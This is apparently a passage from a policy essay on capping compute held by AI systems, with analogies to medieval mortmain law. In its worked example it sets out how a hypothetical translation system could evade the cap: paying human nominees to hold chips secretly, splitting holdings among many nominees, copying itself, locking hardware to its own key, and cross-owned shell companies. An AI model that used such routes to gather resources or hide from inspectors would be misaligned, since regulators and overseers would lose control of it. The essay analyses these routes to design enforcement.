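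This reply is convincing for land, but it needs a condition for compute because chips wear out. If a rule let an AI system keep its chips but never replace them, the system would lose nothing at first but would lose nearly all its compute within ten years. A legislature that wanted to avoid this gradual seizure would have to let the system replace at least the hardware it needs to run.

Losing compute may also be less final than dying. Hu and Fangting's frozen agents run again when somebody pays, and storing a model costs far less than running it. A government might reasonably promise to store any system that could have welfare and to run it at some minimum level, while limiting everything above that. Storage alone would be a weak promise, because a system gains little from being stored if nobody ever runs it again.

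### A rule for compute, worked through

A rule of this kind applies only if AI systems may hold compute at all, which few voters seem to want. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77 per cent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. But in the same month Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, so some government may try to allow this.

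Suppose one does, and adopts this rule, in which all the figures are invented:

- A holder is an AI system with all its copies. Compute counts as the holder's if a company, trustee or other person keeps it at the system's direction or for its benefit.
- A holder may have up to 100 chips without permission. It needs a licence for any more, whether it buys them, receives them as a gift or leases them for over a year.
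- A holder may replace worn-out chips freely, as long as it stays within its limit.
- A licence lasts five years. Every holder pays a yearly charge of 2 per cent of the value of its chips.

A translation system directs a company that has no human members. The company earns fees from publishers. It has 80 chips and is seeking 60 more, which would bring its total to 140, so it needs a licence for the 40 above 100.

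A workable test of whether software counts as a holder is whether some person can remove it and keep the chips. A supermarket that lets software order its computing capacity should not need a licence, because its owners can do this. Nobody can do so at the translation company, so the software there counts as a holder.

Founders could try to hide the lack of a human owner. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) discusses Shawn Bayern's method of putting a program in control of a company. Yampolskiy describes a more elaborate version in which a founder sets up two companies, puts a different AI system in charge of each, makes each company a member of the other, and withdraws. Each company then has an owner on paper, so regulators would have to follow the chain of ownership until they reached a human or came back to where they started.

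The limit is harder to apply when a system can copy itself. If the translation system made nine copies of itself and each of the ten had 80 chips, none would need a licence. Counted together, they would have 800 chips and need a licence for 700. Medieval law treated each abbey separately, which was reasonable because each had its own monks and interests. Copies of one model may have exactly the same goals, but they can also diverge. Hu and Fangting report that Spore.fun's agents developed different ideologies merely from exposure to social media. Counting copies together is the safer default, though two systems that had become rivals would then have to share one allowance.

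Before licensing a gift of land to the Church, medieval officials asked a local jury who would lose by it. Regulators could ask similar questions about the 40 chips, such as whether the local grid has power to spare and who else would buy the chips. They could also require a human board with authority to overrule the system. Rothenberg supports this kind of guardianship, observing that even a thirteen-year-old with Einstein's intelligence needs a guardian to own property.

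A nominee could defeat the rule. If the regulators refuse, the system could pay a woman named Anna $20,000 a year to buy 60 chips with its money, register them in her name and run whatever it sends her. Anna would be doing what the three neighbours did when they held a farm for a priory. Under the rule, her chips would count as the system's, just as land held for a priory's use counted as the priory's after 1391, but somebody would have to prove that she held them for the system.

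Requiring a human owner would not help, because Anna is a human owner. Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. If the owner dies and the heir does not claim the agent, a community votes on a new steward. If the vote fails, the agent passes to a common pool, much as land without an heir fell to the lord. They conclude that the strongest attack on such a mandate is a synthetic human, a false identity that passes every check. It may be simpler to pay a real person with a bank account a small fee to act as the owner.

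The system is vulnerable because it depends on Anna's loyalty. At $30,000 each, the chips are worth $1.8 million, and she could keep them if courts refused to enforce the secret agreement. The law could go further and let her keep them openly if she reported the scheme. Choosing between $20,000 a year and $1.8 million would give her the same motive to help enforce the law as a lord had in 1280.

The system could hire sixty nominees to hold one chip each, so that each had only $30,000 to gain. It could also lock the chips so that they run nothing without its key. A reward this large would also tempt dishonest people to offer themselves as nominees to careless systems, or to accuse honest ones. Paying the reward only after a court had found a breach would prevent some of these abuses.

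The chip seller knows that Anna bought the hardware, and the data centre knows who pays the electricity bill, but neither can easily tell who decides what the chips do. An investigator might notice that money from the translation company reached Anna's account a week before she placed the order, or that her chips spend all day translating for the same publishers. Sealed hardware would hide even the translation work. Hu and Fangting describe agents that run where nobody can inspect them, including the people who deployed them.

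The monasteries' registers listed purchases missing from the Crown's rolls, but historians read the registers centuries too late for anyone to enforce the law. A licence could require an AI system to keep complete records of its payments and instructions and open them to inspectors every year. This would help with systems that applied for a licence, but would do little about any that never applied or whose companies were all abroad.

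Suppose the regulators had granted the licence. The 40 extra chips cost $1.2 million, and their value falls by 30 per cent a year. The 2 per cent charge on their value would come to $24,000 in the first year and about $67,000 over five years. Like the yearly equivalent of a death tax calculated earlier, the charge would barely slow a system that earned high returns.

The expiry date has more effect. After five years the system must apply again or return to its limit of 100 chips. By then the 40 extra chips are worth about $202,000, or 17 per cent of the $1.2 million they cost, so a refusal takes away little property. The system does lose the right to replace them, but it keeps its first 100 chips, enough to run twelve copies if each needs eight. An expiry date is therefore milder for compute than for land that keeps its value, where a refusal would cost the owner the full $1.2 million.

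Renewal would also give outsiders a regular opportunity to intervene, much as an abbot's death did. But it would do little good if regulators renewed every licence automatically, as they might when busy. The charge gives them another reason to approve renewals, because the treasury loses revenue from each refusal, just as the medieval Crown lost a fee when it refused a licence. Regulators could refuse more easily if the charge went into a fund that neither they nor the treasury controlled.
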